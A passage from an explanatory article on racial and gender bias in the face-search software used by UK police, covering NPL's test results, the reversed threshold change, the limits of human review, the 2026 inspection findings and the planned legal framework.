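where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With σ = 0.053 for both groups, and means of 0.730 for Black women and 0.645 for white women, the formula comes close to NPL's results. At thresholds of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 it gives 71%, 35% and 9% for Black women, and 15%, 2% and 0.2% for white women. A difference of 0.085 in the average score is therefore enough to produce most of the disparity. It has such a large effect on the ratio at 0.80 because that threshold is far out in the tail of the white women's curve, where very few scores remain.

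Setting a separate threshold for each group could equalise the false positive rates. But someone would first have to judge the suspect's race and sex from the probe image, and the search would miss more matches in the group with the higher threshold.

The real database is also about 105 times larger than the one in the test, which gives a wrong face many more chances to score highly. If each photograph in a group had the same small, independent chance of a false match, a database k times larger would turn a rate p into

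1 − (1 − p)^k

The growth would differ between groups, because the real database is unlikely to hold equal numbers of each. If its mix resembled recent arrests, it would have about 6 times as many Black women as the test and 84 times as many white women. Assuming that false matches come only from the suspect's own group, the rates at 0.80 would rise to about 49% for Black women and 8% for white women. The ratio between them would be 6 instead of 100, but both groups would have far more false matches. These figures are rough, and real probe images are often blurred or taken from a bad angle, which complicates the estimates further.

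### Whether the training data was to blame

Cognitec may have trained its software on too few Black women, which could lead it to score different Black women's faces as too similar. As with the 2017 face classifiers, the outputs alone can't confirm this, because other factors, such as the way cameras expose darker skin, could also shift the scores. An imbalance in the database can't have caused the gaps in this test, since each group had about the same number of photographs.

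A general shortage of Black and Asian faces in the training data also doesn't explain the results well. Asian volunteers had many false positives at 0.80 but were the easiest to find at 0.90, so their scores seem to have been higher for both right and wrong matches. Black men had few false positives and were the hardest to find, which suggests their scores were lower for both. A shortage could still be part of the explanation, but measuring its effect would require examining the training data or retraining the software with a different mix of faces.

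Police forces may not be able to get that information. Computer Weekly's *UK police double down on ‘improved’ facial recognition* describes a 2020 Court of Appeal judgment against South Wales Police over live facial recognition, which scans passers-by. The supplier, NEC, had refused to give the force details of its system, so the force couldn't fully assess it. NPL later tested NEC's software and found no significant difference between groups at a threshold of 0.6. At 0.58 and 0.56, false positives rose and affected more Black people than Asian or white people. Two vendors' products showed a similar imbalance at lower thresholds, which could reflect similar training data or another shared cause.

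### The correction and its reversal

Signs of the problem had appeared before NPL's more detailed test. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the Home Office tested an updated version of the police software in 2022. The update returned seven times as many correct matches as its predecessor, but it had more false positives for women than for men, and its performance varied by race.

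In September 2024, police chiefs learned of NPL's findings. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. According to internal documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, this greatly reduced the bias by race, age and gender. The change also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave "results of limited benefit", and the NPCC reversed the change the following month.

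When the share of searches returning a match fell from 56% to 14%, investigators lost useful leads only where the missing matches were correct. The laboratory figures allow a rough estimate of how many were. Suppose the higher threshold finds 92% of the people who are in the database and returns no wrong faces, as 0.90 did in the test. For 14 of every 100 searches to return a match, about 15 of the 100 suspects must be in the database. The lower threshold would find all 15, and its other 41 matches would be false, so the correction would have removed mostly false matches.

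All 56 matches could also be correct, if real probes are so poor that correct matches often get low scores. The higher threshold would then lose 42 real suspects. The truth is probably in between, and police could have narrowed the range by checking what became of a sample of the lost matches. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found that about 98% of Police Scotland's face searches gave no lead. That makes it harder to believe that most possible matches are correct, although Scottish officers may search for different kinds of suspects.

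Police use of the software then grew with official encouragement. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* describes a 2025 report in which the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" face search and to try it before closing an investigation.

The Home Office published NPL's report on 4 December 2025, about 15 months after police chiefs learned of the bias. It said that the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances", and that at the threshold police used, it found the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the database. In NPL's table, the software reached that figure only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, and the gaps between groups were large at all of those thresholds. The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use.

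### Human review and its limits

The Home Office's main defence is that two people must look at a match and investigators must find other evidence before they act on it. After the test, police reissued their training and guidance.

Face search helps to solve some crimes. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) reports that an identification takes minutes, compared with about fourteen days before. Elsewhere, the Home Office describes a man who, after a search identified him, admitted to burgling 79 properties, and an attack on a vulnerable woman in her home, for which police had a suspect's name within 10 minutes. But these cases don't show whether a higher threshold would have missed the offenders.

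NPL left human review out of its test, so its results don't measure how many false matches reviewers catch. Reviewers have a hard task because the software has already picked out the people who look most like the suspect. Even good reviewers would not necessarily reduce the disparity between groups. If they rejected 95% of the wrong faces in every group, a rate of 9.9% would fall to about 0.5% and a rate of 0.1% to 0.005%. Far fewer people would wrongly come under suspicion, but the ratio between the groups' rates would stay the same.

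Review has failed in at least one case. In *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, Wilding and Booth report that police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, at home in Southampton over a burglary in a city he had never visited. The software had confused him with another man of South Asian heritage. Police held him for close to 10 hours, and he is claiming damages. A single arrest can't show that the software's bias caused the error, because the software also misidentifies white people.

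As of November 2025, forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from these searches to the NPCC. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC), whose members hold forces to account locally, still called the bias "concerning". DIGIT quotes the APCC's view that the lack of evidence of harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design".

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He also objected that wrong matches waste police time. This weakens even the practical case for the lower threshold, because a count of possible matches includes false leads as if they were benefits.

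Regulators objected to the secrecy as well. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces privacy law, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before. It called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and police. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* recounts an earlier case, in which a previous biometrics commissioner, MacGregor, discovered at a meeting of police chiefs that face search had gone live five days before.

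### What inspectors found in 2026

In December 2025 the Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces used the software. On 11 November 2026 the inspectors reported on retrospective facial recognition (RFR), the official name for this kind of search. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on The Guardian's coverage, quotes their finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did not make enough further enquiries before acting on a match. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action.

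These findings weaken the claim that human review protects people from the bias. The inspectors also confirmed that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some users had uploaded probe images that were blurred or showed several faces, which made the results less reliable.

*Facial recognition technology* (2026), by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, adds that inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. The NPCC may have counted its 56% and 14% differently, but a rate of 74% makes it unlikely that police have gone back to the higher threshold. CaraComp also reports that police don't always log their searches. Without a log, a wrongly suspected person can't find out what led the police to them, and an auditor can't calculate how often matches are wrong for each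 group.

Inspectors found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. This exposes people who should not be in the database to false matches. Police have known about the problem since at least February 2022, when, according to Computer Weekly, the NPCC's lead on records management warned chief constables that keeping an estimated 19 million images was potentially unlawful.

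The ICO's own audits of police forces had similar results. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* lists the improvements the ICO wanted, including better training, clear records, and limits on where probe images come from and how long forces keep them. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that forces complied less well in retrospective searches than in live facial recognition.

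### The replacement and the planned law

The Home Office's long-term remedy is a new algorithm from another company, Idemia, which the National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested on the same set of photographs. In December 2025 the Home Office planned operational tests for early 2026 and expected to have the algorithm in use that year. But according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, forces will get it only "from next year", so the old software appears to be still in use. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the Cognitec version that was tested dates from 2020, and the company has updated its algorithm several times since.

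The November announcement describes the new algorithm as "without bias". The Home Office had earlier claimed only that police can use it "at settings with no significant demographic variation". The old software also had such a setting for false positives. At a threshold of 0.85, NPL found no statistically significant demographic differences in them, and the software still found 97.4% of the people in the database. With only 60 Black women among the volunteers, however, the test could have missed a real difference. Results in practice will depend on the threshold, and the Home Office has said only that the test findings will inform the settings.

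A more accurate algorithm can still have widely different error rates across demographic groups. CaraComp cites research in which the best-performing system as of March 2025 produced false positives 358 times as often for women from West Africa who were over 65 as for men from Eastern Europe between 35 and 50. This ratio compares two extreme groups and can be large even when both rates are tiny, so it gives little indication of how many people the system would wrongly flag.

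The government also announced on 4 November 2026 that it would legislate. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes specific legal powers and duties for the police and a single oversight body to replace the current patchwork. Police would have to use technology that had been independently tested, including for bias by age, gender and race. If a force broke the rules, the new body could seek a court injunction to stop it using the technology. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reports that rights groups had written to the Home Office in June, setting out what they called the "minimum, necessary" protections.

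A regulator with access to the test results and power over the threshold might have prevented the 2024 reversal. Compulsory testing would not have, because police leaders already had an independent test and knew its findings. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomes the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asks who will decide whether a particular use of the technology is acceptable and whether the new body will have enough money and expertise. The government intends to put the framework in a Police Reform Bill, which it had not introduced in Parliament when Webster wrote on 17 November.
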